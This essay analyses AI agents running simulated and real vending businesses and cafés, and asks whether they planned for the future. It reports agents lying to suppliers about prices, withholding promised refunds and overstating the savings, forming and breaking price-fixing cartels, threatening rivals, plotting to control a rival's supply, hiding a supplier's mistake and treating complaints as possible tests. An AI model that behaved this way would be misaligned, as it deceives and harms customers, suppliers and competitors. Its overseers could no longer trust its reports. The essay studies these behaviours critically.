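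The scoring rules do not explain the order either. Since stock counts at cost in AutoVend, buying 80 more units could not raise the agent's net assets, and storing them lowered the total slightly. An agent that wanted to accumulate goods for their own sake might have bought them, but it would have had no obvious reason to choose the same 21 products in the same combination each time. The simplest explanation, and probably the right one, is that the agent kept resending an order that had once made sense.

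This case comes close to the test suggested earlier, in which an experimenter adds a large figure to the stock report and watches whether the order changes. It is weaker evidence because AutoVend's daily message gives only the warehouse total, and the agent has to ask for the figure for each product. Kimi may have ignored the 2,158 units or never looked them up.

Another run suggests that Kimi sometimes relied on the total number of items in stock. On day 170, it tried to restock seven machines from a warehouse holding 4,701 items, more than all 20 machines could hold. The simulator rejected all 49 of its instructions because the warehouse didn't have enough of the products it requested. Kimi then ended the day and waited for a delivery. Shi and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common they are.

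The supermarket simulation in *RetailBench* (2026) also has ageing stock and delayed deliveries, but an agent can fail before the simulation ends. Only a few of the seven models lasted the full 180 days, and even the best finished far behind a reference strategy that had access to hidden information. *RetailBench* attributes these results to agents gathering too little evidence, making superficial decisions and lacking a consistent long-term policy. Those faults would produce both surpluses and shortages, as they did in AutoVend.

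### Napkins, gloves and bread

Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, became known for its surplus orders. Besides the 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) lists four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Willison adds nine litres of coconut milk, industrial-sized bin bags and 120 eggs. The café had no stove, and when the staff pointed out that they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

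If 30 customers a day take two napkins each, 6,000 napkins last 100 days, and napkins are cheap and don't spoil. The café would eventually use the gloves too. A manager who bought both in bulk to save on price and deliveries would be investing sensibly, though on too large a scale for a small café. Nothing in either account suggests that Mona reasoned this way.

The eggs are harder to justify, because storing them would never have made them useful. Mona bought the canned tomatoes because fresh ones kept spoiling, which was at least an attempt to solve a recurring problem.

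Bread is the best test of whether Mona was planning its stock, since it has to be ordered a day ahead and soon goes stale. AP reports that Mona sometimes ordered far too much and on other days missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The repeated missed orders make it unlikely that Mona was deliberately building up supplies.

Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told AP that Mona's limited context window likely caused the ordering problems, and that the agent "completely forgets" old orders once they drop out of it. This would explain repeat purchases. It explains the eggs less well, since Mona's mistake there was about the kitchen, not an earlier order. It would explain the 6,000 napkins only if Mona bought them in several orders, and AP gives only the total.

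Andon Labs could check whether forgetting is the cause by looking at the order dates. If it is, Mona should reorder napkins soon after the previous order has left the context window, and a list of recent orders at the top of every prompt should stop the repeat orders. If Mona still ordered too much with the list in view, something else would be the cause.

### Over-ordering without forgetting

A list may not solve everything. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had language models play the Beer Distribution Game, a classic exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order from the next in line. Customer demand varied randomly between zero and eight units per round. Each agent paid for holding stock and for failing to fill orders. The game lasted only 20 rounds, so an overfull context window probably doesn't explain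 what the agents did.

Goods on the way should reduce the next order by as much as goods on the shelf. Jiang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much weight the agents gave to each, and in every set-up the agents gave too little to the goods on the way. An agent that wants 40 cans in total, has 10 and is waiting for 30 should order none. If it treats each can on the way as half a can, it orders 15, and a few days later it has an unintended surplus.

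The bias appeared in DeepSeek and GPT models, including GPT-5, and it also appears in people who play the same game. Models with stronger reasoning had lower costs and steadier orders, but they still underweighted deliveries. Agents ordered more steadily when they were given information about stock elsewhere in the chain. Nobody has published the same analysis for the newest models, which may do better.

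A different bias appears when each order covers a single period, as with the café's bread. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) gave three models a task where average demand was 150 units. With one pattern of demand, the best order for a high-margin product was 225, because running out of it is expensive. For low-margin products, the best order was below the average. The models' orders stayed close to 150 in both cases, so they bought too little of the high-margin product and too much of the low-margin one. An agent can therefore end up with leftover low-margin goods just by ordering the average.

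Models can also reason well about stock. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes Google's Gemini checking the recommendations of a standard ordering formula for a clothing item. The formula's recommended order was zero because it counted 936 units as already on the way. Gemini worked out that some of these had been lost, lowered the count to 390 and ordered 210 more. This is much better evidence of planning than a full warehouse, because the agent revised its estimate of what it would have later and changed the order to match. Gemini's judgement was worse in another example from the study, where it kept adjusting its forecast to patterns in the sales figures that were probably noise.

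### Candles and metal cubes

Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market in San Francisco, has a reputation for buying candles. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes candles in all shapes, sizes and smells, but also mentions just four copies of a book about mushrooms and two boxes of a game. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* says the agent bought too many types of scented candle, which is a different mistake from holding months of supply. Luna's creators told a reporter that it was pretty decent at managing inventory.

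Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale in the shop. It may have been trying to recover the money or have forgotten what they were for. The Star mentions the episode as an example of the agent's poor memory, which fits the second explanation. Either way, there is no sign that Luna bought the covers for later use.

In Project Vend, an employee light-heartedly asked Claudius for a tungsten cube, others joined in, and Claudius was soon selling what it called "specialty metal items". It bought the cubes in response to real evidence of demand, so the purchases were not irrational. Claudius lost money on the large batch because of its pricing, and would have done so even if every cube had sold the same day. According to Anthropic, it monitored its stock of ordinary products and reordered them when they ran low.

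Claudius later announced a "Custom Concierge" service that took pre-orders for specialised items, though this was also an employee's suggestion. With pre-orders, a shop can find out what customers want before it spends money on stock, so it is less likely to end up with unwanted items like the cubes.

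## Did they build trust with customers and suppliers?

A business can also invest in its reputation. A shop that refunds a customer for a stale chocolate bar loses a few dollars today and gets them back only if the customer returns or recommends the shop. Similarly, an agent that doesn't lie to a supplier about having a cheaper offer from a rival may pay more for this week's order, and it benefits only if the supplier later gives it better terms for having been reliable.

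In purely financial terms, a refund is worth paying when

q × V > r

Here r is the refund, V is the profit from the customer's later purchases, and q is how much the refund raises the chance of those purchases. Suppose the refund is $3.50 and the customer would buy one drink a week, at a profit of $1, for the remaining 30 weeks of the year. V is then $30, so the refund has to raise the chance of keeping the customer by about 12 percentage points to pay for itself. If customers forget how the shop treated them, q is zero and the refund never pays for itself, no matter how far ahead the agent plans.

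### Do simulated customers and suppliers remember?

Andon Labs' documentation for Vending-Bench 2 gives the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as examples of what influences sales. How the customer was treated in the past is not among them, though there could be influences it doesn't list. It does list refund demands among the difficulties added since the original benchmark. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes customers in the Arena as almost always choosing the cheapest products, which leaves little room for loyalty.

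Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have known something about the sales formula. 新智元 quotes it recalling from the Vending-Bench paper that each product has a price elasticity (how sharply sales fall as the price rises), a reference price and a base level of sales. None of these depends on how the agent has treated anyone. But that paper describes the first version of the benchmark, and Andon Labs may have changed the formula when it added complaints.

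It is less clear whether an agent could benefit from building trust with suppliers. In the first Vending-Bench, a language model wrote the suppliers' emails. If Vending-Bench 2 works the same way, a supplier could respond to anything in its correspondence with the agent, including a history of regular orders. Andon Labs does not describe any record of an agent's conduct that other suppliers could consult. Suppliers can also go out of business, which leaves an agent less time to benefit from loyalty.

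An agent that neglects its reputation in Vending-Bench 2 is therefore probably not being short-sighted. Andon Labs could check whether refunds affect later sales by comparing sales after the agent pays a refund with sales after it refuses one, keeping prices the same. But an agent that doesn't remember the paper has to guess how customers will react, and if it cared about next month's sales, it would at least consider their reaction. Its reasoning when it refuses a refund is therefore better evidence of whether it cares about future sales than the refusal itself.

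### Refunds in the simulation

In the best-known case, Claude Opus 4.6 promised $3.50 to a simulated customer called Bonnie, who had complained about an expired Snickers bar, and never sent it. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning, in which it first thought that every dollar counts and finally argued that the time spent answering more emails would be worth more than $3.50. Inc. quotes Andon Labs' list of the model's misconduct, which includes lying to customers about refunds.

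Opus 4.6 did weigh one downside against another, but in the quoted reasoning it didn't consider whether Bonnie would buy from the machine again. Its argument about time is also weak, because a Vending-Bench 2 run lasts a year no matter how many messages the agent uses. In a real shop, promising a refund and not paying it is usually worse than refusing one, because the customer can also complain about the broken promise.

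At the end of the year, Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and said it had saved hundreds of dollars. So it counted the unpaid refunds as a gain, whether or not it had planned them. The amount may be too high, because Opus 4.6 would have had to refuse about 57 refunds of $3.50 each to save even $200.

The agent may also have taken its instructions as permission. According to Claude World, they told it to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance after a year. If customers don't remember, keeping Bonnie's $3.50 serves that goal, so the agent could have kept it without disliking refunds or being attached to money.

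TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers even less, $8.54 in total over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If both totals cover the same six runs, the difference is about $108 a run, or roughly 1% of either model's average balance when it played alone. Opus 5 therefore gained little from refusing to pay.

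In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and tokens by ignoring refund emails, since there was no clear penalty. This is more forward-looking than Opus 4.6's argument because it considers the later consequences of a refusal. As far as the documentation shows, Opus 5 was also right. The same reasoning would be dangerous in a real shop, where an agent might see no penalty for weeks and then find that its regular customers had left.

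Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 considering whether to skip a payment, on the grounds that customers were "part of the simulation anyway". An agent that plans carefully for the whole year could reason the same way, so the remark is weak evidence of how far ahead Fable 5 was planning.

However, an agent that suspects a complaint is a test has a reason to pay the refund if it thinks someone is grading its honesty. Fable 5.2 took customers' complaints for test questions, according to 新智元. Refund totals alone could not show whether an agent paid for this reason or because it wanted repeat business.

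### What the agents told suppliers

Suppliers were worth more to the agents than complaining customers, because a lower wholesale price saves money on every later order. The agents worked hard to get lower prices, and several lied. The table draws on Claude World, Andon Labs' September post and Miranda's (2026) *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar*.

| Model | Claim to a supplier | Truth |
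|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | It ordered more than 500 units a month from this supplier alone | It had also bought from competitors |
| Claude Opus 5 | It had opened a box and found the wrong items | It made the story up |
| Claude Opus 5.5, day 6 | Its current supplier charged $1.00 per soda | It was paying $1.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, day 200 | Its last supplier had charged $0.95 for a can of Coca-Cola | It had paid about $1.20 |
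| Grok 4.7, day 303 | Another wholesaler charged $2.45 for cola | That wholesaler charged $2.55 |

Some of these lies got the agents better deals. Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by claiming to be a loyal customer, but placed only one more order with that supplier. Opus 5 received 72 free units. On day 6, the new supplier matched the price that Opus 5.5 had made up, which would save the agent $84 on an order of 240 cans.

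Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by saying it was loyal, which the simulated supplier evidently valued. A real wholesaler could check how much the customer had ordered, and might withdraw the discount when the orders for 500 units a month didn't come. Since the simulated supplier gave the discount first, an agent didn't need to earn it.

Models often misremember figures, so a false price isn't always a lie. In the September post, Andon Labs counts a statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number deliberately. Opus 5.5 clearly lied by this standard on day 200, when it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as its price history. It also claimed to have bought from the previous supplier for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. The evidence that Opus 4.6 lied about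 having quotes of $0.50 to $0.80 for crisps is weaker. Claude World reports that the quotes appeared nowhere in the simulation data, but that would also be true if the model had misremembered them.

When Opus 5.5 lied on day 6, almost the whole year lay ahead, so running out of time can't explain the lie. A good reputation with suppliers would also have been worth more then than at any later point. Either Opus 5.5 didn't think about its reputation or it judged, probably correctly, that suppliers would never share information with each other.

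Grok 4.7 provides the best evidence that an agent planned ahead. When suppliers mistakenly sent it the same shipment twice, it concealed the error, and it wrote in its notes that it would do the same with future deliveries.

Agents didn't need to lie to get a high score. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra told no lies all year, and it had the highest average balance of any model at the time. GPT-6 Sol falsely told one supplier that another had quoted $23.99 and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw, and it finished about $1,100 behind Astra. This doesn't prove that honesty helped Astra, which also cost about eight times as much to run as Sol.

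Claude Opus 4.8 was also honest with suppliers, but it did badly. Andon Labs found no deception in its runs, but the model accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated and sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". A membership is normally an investment, because the buyer pays now for cheaper goods later, but this fee was more than Opus 4.6's average bank balance after a full year. Trusting suppliers can be as expensive as failing to win their trust, and Opus 4.8 seems to have checked them much less than Opus 4.7 did.

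### Reasons for being honest

Older models gave different reasons for behaving well. Andon Labs' post on Opus 4.8 quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5 describing its "honest strategy" and adding that "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion." Sonnet 4.5 was rejecting a price agreement with rivals, so the quotation isn't direct evidence of how it treated customers or suppliers.

It isn't clear that Sonnet 4.5 expected honesty to increase its profits. The words "strategy" and "short-term" could mean it had a larger, later gain in mind. But it mentions no such gain, and it puts ethics above profit instead of arguing that ethics would be more profitable in the end. It seems more likely that Sonnet 4.5 was willing to lose money to be honest and expected nothing back. If so, its honesty was not an investment, though it would still be a good trait in a shopkeeper.

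Andon Labs contrasts this with Opus 4.8, which turned down one agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". The company concludes that Opus 4.8 declined unethical actions out of fear of the consequences rather than on ethical grounds. Fear of the consequences fits the definition of investing better than an ethical motive does, because the agent gives up a profit now to avoid a possible penalty later.

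An experimenter could distinguish the two motives by changing the consequences. Suppose the instructions said that nobody in the simulation would ever punish the agent or remember what it did. An agent that is honest for later benefits should become less honest, while one that is honest on principle should not change. The experimenter could also add a penalty, by making customers stop buying for a month after a refused refund and letting the agent see this in its sales. If Opus 5 was really reasoning about penalties, it should then start paying refunds.

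Fable 5 told a supplier that "a competing distributor" had quoted less, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect the misconduct than on how much harm it would cause. Such an agent would protect its reputation only where customers could check on it. The company warns against reading too much into one evaluation, and the model might equally have refused because its training covered fraud more thoroughly than haggling.

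### Customers who could come back

Project Vend is a better place to look for investment in reputation, because its customers were office workers who could return the next day. It also ran on Sonnet 4.5 in its later months, though the agent's job and instructions differed from those in the simulation.

In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a database of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, and a tool for making feedback forms. An agent could use these to follow up on late orders or offer regular customers better deals, but Anthropic doesn't describe Claudius doing either.

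Claudius had promised over-optimistic delivery times in the first phase, and the compulsory checks made its answers more accurate. Quoting realistic times is an investment in trust, because the shop loses some orders now to disappoint fewer customers later. However, Anthropic made that choice for Claudius by requiring the checks.

Refunds and store credits increased under Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, but they don't seem to have been a second investment. Seymour approved most of Claudius's requests for leniency, and a manager who wanted repeat business would probably have been more selective. Seymour did at least raise the idea of repairing a relationship. In one message, it asked Claudius to monitor tungsten quotes for "urgent service recovery", which is business language for making amends to a dissatisfied customer.

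Anthropic compares the agents' decisions to those of a friend who just wants to be nice. Customers might well return to a shop run this way, but their reason might be to get another refund.

Claudius also believed its customers too readily. It accepted one employee's claim, made without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg". When another employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also planned to message the thieves, whom nobody had identified, and demand payment.

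In the longest commitment of the second phase, an employee asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in all. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it fell, the customer would pay the shop. At $0.80 a pound, for example, the shop would owe $60.

Seymour wrote that the same arrangement might work for other bulk orders, so it was thinking beyond this one sale. But the idea came from the customer, and Seymour had taken the $0.65 from the middle of one supplier's price range. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Seymour cancelled the plan when another employee pointed this out.

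Claudius had less opportunity to build trust with suppliers. It could find and compare them online, but Anthropic withheld the means to pay so that a human would check every purchase. Andon Labs' safety report describes a similar arrangement at its other vending machines, where the agents chose the suppliers but Andon Labs could help with ordering and restocking for a fee. A wholesaler that judged these agents by how promptly they paid would mostly have been judging Andon Labs. Anthropic reports no invented quotes in the second phase, but this is weak evidence of whether Claudius would have used them in a direct negotiation.

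Mona has had more freedom at the Stockholm café, where PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs gave it a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. Distill Intelligence briefly mentions a loss-making event held for "strategic exposure", and also credits the agent with closing business deals, hosting AI agent events and accepting promotional offers. Even if Mona planned the loss, exposure can bring people in once without earning their trust or giving them a reason to return. A dependable supply of sandwiches would probably have done more to build trust with regulars, but Mona sometimes forgot to order the bread.

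## Did they make and keep agreements with rivals, or seek power over them?

In Vending-Bench Arena, agents deal with rivals as well as customers and suppliers. Rival agents can undercut one another or agree by email to keep prices up. Keeping such an agreement can be an investment, because an agent gives up sales today that it could win by charging a few cents less, and it benefits only if its rivals keep their prices high too.

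### What it costs to keep an agreement

Suppose two agents buy cola at $1 a can and agree to sell it at $2.50. Customers buy 20 cans a day, ten from each machine, so each agent makes $15 a day. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest product, so an agent that dropped its price to $2.40 could sell all 20 cans that day and make $28, which is $13 more than it would make by keeping the agreement.

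If the rival then cuts its own price and both end up at $1.50, each agent makes $5 a day, $10 less than under the agreement. If the rival reacts after one day, the agent that broke the agreement is worse off by the second day of low prices. If the rival takes a week to notice, the agent gains $91 but loses that gain after about nine days of low prices. With months still to go, keeping the agreement pays better, as long as the rival would have kept it too.

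An agent gives up almost nothing by proposing an agreement. If it persuades its rivals to raise prices and then undercuts them, it has made no sacrifice for a later benefit. How long a model kept its own prices up is therefore stronger evidence of investing than how many cartels (groups of competitors that agree on prices) it joined.

In the September results, GPT-6 Sol ended the year with an average of about $3,900 less in the Arena than when it played alone. Grok 4.7 ended with about $2,600 less and Claude Opus 5.5 with about $1,100 less. An agreement with rivals could recover only the part of the difference that came from lower prices, because the agents would still have to share customers.

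### Which models made agreements

Claude Opus 4.6 recruited every other agent in its Arena game into a price-fixing cartel. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 agreed with it to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When they accepted, Opus 4.6 wrote "My pricing coordination worked!", though it could not yet know whether they would charge those prices.

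Claude Opus 4.8 acted on one agreement it had accepted by raising the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, which could lose it sales if the other agents didn't raise theirs. Andon Labs reports that a few steps later the model wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". But a run takes about 8 to 16 messages per simulated day, so this may have been less than a day later. Opus 4.8 also took part in market allocation, in which competitors divide a market among themselves instead of fixing a price.

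Claude Fable 5 colluded more readily than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Andon Labs ran five Arena games with the three models, and Fable 5 started every price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, but GPT-5.5 never accepted any. In Andon Labs' other internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference in cartel counts could be due to chance, since two models equally likely to form cartels would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

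Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to rival agents as Opus 4.8. Andon Labs doesn't think this fully explains the cartels, because the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice as high as Opus 4.8's.

In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement to Owen, a rival who was also suffering from the price cuts, and calling it "market stabilization". It reasoned that, at worst, Owen would ignore the proposal, but Owen could have done more harm by accepting it, waiting for Fable 5 to raise its prices and then undercutting it. In another passage, Fable 5 did weigh a risk against a payoff that "could be significant", so it had some later gain in mind.

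In the newest Arena results, from September 2026, Andon Labs found no collusion by Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7, although Grok lied to its rivals. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times, or seven or eight times per game. Its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. But Opus 5 played against different rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which may account for part of the change. Andon Labs could check by running both versions of Opus against the same opponents.

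Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is harder to classify. The result that 新智元 relays comes from solo games, in which Fable 5.2 suspected its trading partners were fake. An agent with that suspicion might see little point in a long-term agreement.

Rejecting a cartel doesn't show that an agent ignores the future. An agent that cared only about today's sales would undercut its rivals, but so would one that planned carefully and expected them to cheat. An agent that thought price-fixing was wrong would refuse to join no matter how much it expected to earn.

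### Broken truces

Opus 5 made agreements readily but often didn't keep them. Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements for Opus 5, two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by TechFeed. If the count covers Opus 5's six Arena games, it broke nearly two agreements per game. A fair comparison would also need the number of agreements each model made, since a model that made fewer had fewer it could break.

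Opus 5 once promised its rivals a year-long truce, then undercut their prices 12 days later. It may have planned this from the start, but if it only wanted to exploit its rivals' higher prices, it had no obvious reason to wait 12 days. It may also have changed its mind when sales were slow, or lost track of the promise after a hundred or more messages. Its notes from the day of the truce would help us tell which explanation is right.

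According to TechFeed, Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut it. Forgetting is a less likely explanation here. In the cola example, a week's delay raises the gain from $13 to $91. Keeping quiet made the breach more profitable, though Opus 5 may not have worked this out.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also inconsistent. Vending Times reports that the models began coordinating after learning they would compete on a busy San Francisco street, and that Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. Sol could have been setting a trap for its rivals, or it could equally have made a sensible proposal and then failed to stick to it in reaction to the next day's poor sales.

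Whether breaking a truce is profitable also depends on how rivals respond. If they sign a new truce soon after each breach, the agent that cheated never faces the long period of low prices that would make cheating unprofitable, so even an agent planning for the whole year would profit from breaking truces. To find out whether Opus 5 was short-sighted, Andon Labs could give it a rival that never makes a second agreement with an agent that has broken the first. A far-sighted agent that learned this should keep its promises for longer.

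### Did collusion pay?

The table combines the records in Andon Labs' posts with those in TechFeed, Vending Times and TechRepublic. The models faced different opponents, so the results are comparable only within a set of games.

| Model | Agreements with rivals | Arena result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Accepted some; threatened agents that cut prices | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7; later beat Fable 5 |
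| Claude Fable 5 | Started every agreement in five games | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Accepted none in the games with Fable 5 | Ahead of Fable 5; also beat Opus 4.8 in the earlier games |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games; broke 11 agreements | Behind GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a minimum price; broke two agreements | Won |
| Kimi K3 | Broke one agreement | Behind GPT-5.6 Sol |
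| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected collusion about 30 times | $8,094 |
| GPT-6 Sol | No collusion | $10,530; won three of four games |
| Grok 4.7 | No collusion | $7,930 |

Starting cartels wasn't enough to win, but we can't conclude from the table that it did harm. Fable 5 also did worse than Opus 4.7 when playing alone, and Opus 4.8 was a weak negotiator that often let its machine run nearly empty. Both might have finished even lower without their agreements.

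Opus 5 earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each played alone, but Sol beat it in the Arena. Their solo scores overlap within Andon Labs' margins of error, so Sol may have been just as good at running the shop. Even so, breaking eleven agreements did not give Opus 5 enough of an advantage to win. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 had the highest balance in the competition, but the $11,182 it cites is the model's average from the solo games.

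Within each run, Andon Labs could compare an agent's daily profit before an agreement, while it held and after it collapsed, adjusting for the season. This would be more useful than the final ranking because it would show whether the higher prices made up for the lost sales, and who gained when an agent cheated.

### Making a rival depend on supplies

Some agents tried to gain a lasting advantage over their rivals, for example by becoming their suppliers. Suppose an agent buys cola at $0.80 and a rival pays $1.20. The agent could sell it to the rival for $1.00, which saves the rival money and leaves the agent a small profit. If the rival then stops looking for other suppliers, the agent can raise the price or threaten to stop selling unless the rival charges more in its own machine. The early low-priced sales are an investment in gaining control over the rival.

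The hold may be weak, though, because the rival can email other wholesalers at any time. It stays dependent only until it looks for a better price and finds one.

Fable 5 devised almost exactly this plan. It wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", and Andon Labs says it intended to dictate the competitor's prices. The goal was clearly long-term. But Andon Labs describes this as a plan in one instance, and the quoted reasoning doesn't show Fable 5 selling cheaply for weeks and then making demands. Fable 5 lost in the Arena, so there is no sign that the plan worked.

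Without being told to become a wholesaler, Opus 5 offered other operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing, according to TechFeed. This condition could bring in more than the wholesale profit. If a rival that sells ten cans a day stops undercutting it, Opus 5 can raise the price of every can in its own machine. The agreement is also easier to enforce than one based only on a promise, because Opus 5 can withdraw the discount if the rival cuts prices.

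It is unclear how long Opus 5 kept this up or whether any rival accepted its terms. An offer takes only one email, so the move into wholesale doesn't show that it pursued the advantage over many days. It would be better evidence if Opus 5 had bought more stock than its own machine needed, sold it cheaply for several weeks and kept checking its customers' prices. Whatever it earned from wholesale, it finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

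Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also sold goods to desperate competitors at a markup and steered rivals towards expensive suppliers. The markup brought in money at once and needed no plan. Sending a rival to an expensive supplier is more forward-looking, because it raises the rival's costs on every order until the rival finds a cheaper one. But the agent gives up very little by doing this, so it barely counts as an investment, even if the benefit lasts for months.

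Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used their leverage as suppliers to dictate a competitor's prices, so Opus 5's offer was not entirely new. Andon Labs found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8, which tried to control its rivals with threats instead.

### Reserves as a threat

Opus 4.8 often warned other agents that it would start a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices. For example, after a rival called Eastport cut its prices, Opus 4.8 wrote that "Jordan and I have far deeper reserves; Eastport would bleed out first". It asked Eastport to put its prices back up and promised to hold its own if Eastport did.

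In this argument, cash protects an agent from late deliveries and may also prevent price wars, because rivals know they would lose to an agent that can survive one for longer. A reserve could therefore be useful even if the agent never spends it. But the message doesn't show that Opus 4.8 had saved money for this purpose. It may have noticed that it had more cash and used that fact when it needed an argument.

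The threat was also weaker than it sounded. If both sides sell at cost, each loses little more than the $2 daily fee, assuming the Arena charges the same fee as the solo game. An agent with only $100 could last 50 days before missing a payment, and the simulation wouldn't shut it down for more than ten days after that. To ruin Eastport quickly, Opus 4.8 would have to draw it into selling below cost by doing so first, and would lose money on every can it sold.

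Opus 4.8 made such threats repeatedly, so it was trying to hold its cartels together rather than reacting to a single price cut. But threats take little effort, so an agent shows that it is willing to invest in enforcement only when it carries one out. If Eastport did restore its prices, a single email may have been very profitable, but Opus 4.8 lost its Arena games to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It also charged well above its competitors for Coke and refused to lower its price even when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning", so some of its high prices were probably just mistakes.

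### Is this ordinary business strategy?

The agents may have been only maximising their bank balances, as Andon Labs had told them to, rather than seeking power. Businesses offer bulk discounts, bluff in negotiations and take advantage when a competitor runs out of stock. A human player might do all of this in a game with imaginary customers without being power-hungry in real life.

The instructions may have pushed some models harder than that. According to Distill Intelligence, the instructions in the Mythos Preview test included a threat to shut down less profitable agents. If a cartel earns every member an extra $1,000, their ranking stays the same, so an agent that needs to finish ahead of the others gains more by letting them raise prices and then undercutting them. If Opus 5 had similar instructions, its broken truces would be easier to explain as a way of pursuing its assigned goal.

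The objection is convincing for wholesale trading but less so for cartels. Price-fixing is illegal in the United States, where the simulated business is based, and Fable 5 called it illegal before pursuing it. Opus 4.8 was less sure. It noticed its tool for reporting other agents' unfair behaviour, considered whether someone might report it for collusion, and decided that the rules didn't forbid tacit coordination on prices.

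Agents can also follow an instruction to make money without forming a cartel. GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation and finished ahead of Fable 5, and GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games without colluding. Models with much the same goal behaved very differently, so the goal alone can't explain the cartels. Andon Labs could test how much the instructions matter by adding a sentence that forbids price agreements. If the cartels then disappeared, the agents had probably assumed such agreements were allowed because nothing in the instructions forbade them.

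Andon Labs is concerned about how models will behave outside the game. Its post on Fable 5 argues that models want to behave badly when training has rewarded them for it, and then justify it to themselves. A model that has learned to call price-fixing "market stabilization" could do the same for a real company. According to TechFeed, Petersson adds that nobody has shown that AI models can tell a benchmark from real business as reliably as people tell video games from real life.

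TechRepublic rightly notes that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would act this way in a live business. On 25 July, five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models in its own tests, which, according to TechFeed, used standard audit settings. Both findings can be true, because a model can be honest in an ordinary audit and still break a truce when it has a year to make money and a rival that won't notice the breach for a week.

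## Did their behaviour change when the end was near?

An agent that refunds customers or keeps its prices up for the sake of later profits should stop when too few days remain to earn them. Its behaviour in the last weeks of a run can therefore help show whether it was investing earlier. Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena suit this test best because the agent knows from the start that only its bank balance after one year counts. The real shop and café have no announced last day.

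An end-of-run effect is a change in behaviour that happens because little time is left for a choice to bring a benefit. The same agent on the same date would act differently if it had another year ahead. A change in December is not enough to show this effect, since a lot can change over a year of running a business.

### When a refund stops paying

Suppose a customer asks for $3.50 back, and paying it would bring the agent an extra $0.10 of profit a day on average. (This could be someone who buys one drink a week at a profit of $1, if the refund raises the chance of keeping them by 70 percentage points.) With D days left, the refund is worth paying when

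0.10 × D > 3.50, or D > 35

On day 300, with 65 days left, the refund would bring in $6.50 and would be a good investment. On day 350 it would bring in only $1.50, so the agent would lose $2 by paying it.

The cut-off depends on the size of the refund. For the same customer, a $7 refund stops paying for itself 70 days before the end, while a $1 refund is still worthwhile with 11 days left. An agent that plans carefully would therefore refuse large refunds first and keep paying small ones for weeks. Its refund rate would fall gradually, making it harder to distinguish from an agent that is just becoming less generous.

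All of this applies only if customers remember how the agent treated them. If the agent believes they don't, it has no more financial reason to pay refunds in January than in December.

### The last days of a price agreement

The cola example from the Arena gives a similar rule for agreements. An agent that undercuts its rival gains $13 a day until the rival notices, and then loses $10 a day, compared with keeping the agreement, for the rest of the run. If the rival takes k days to notice and D days are left, keeping the agreement pays when

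10 × (D − k) > 13 × k, or D > 2.3 × k

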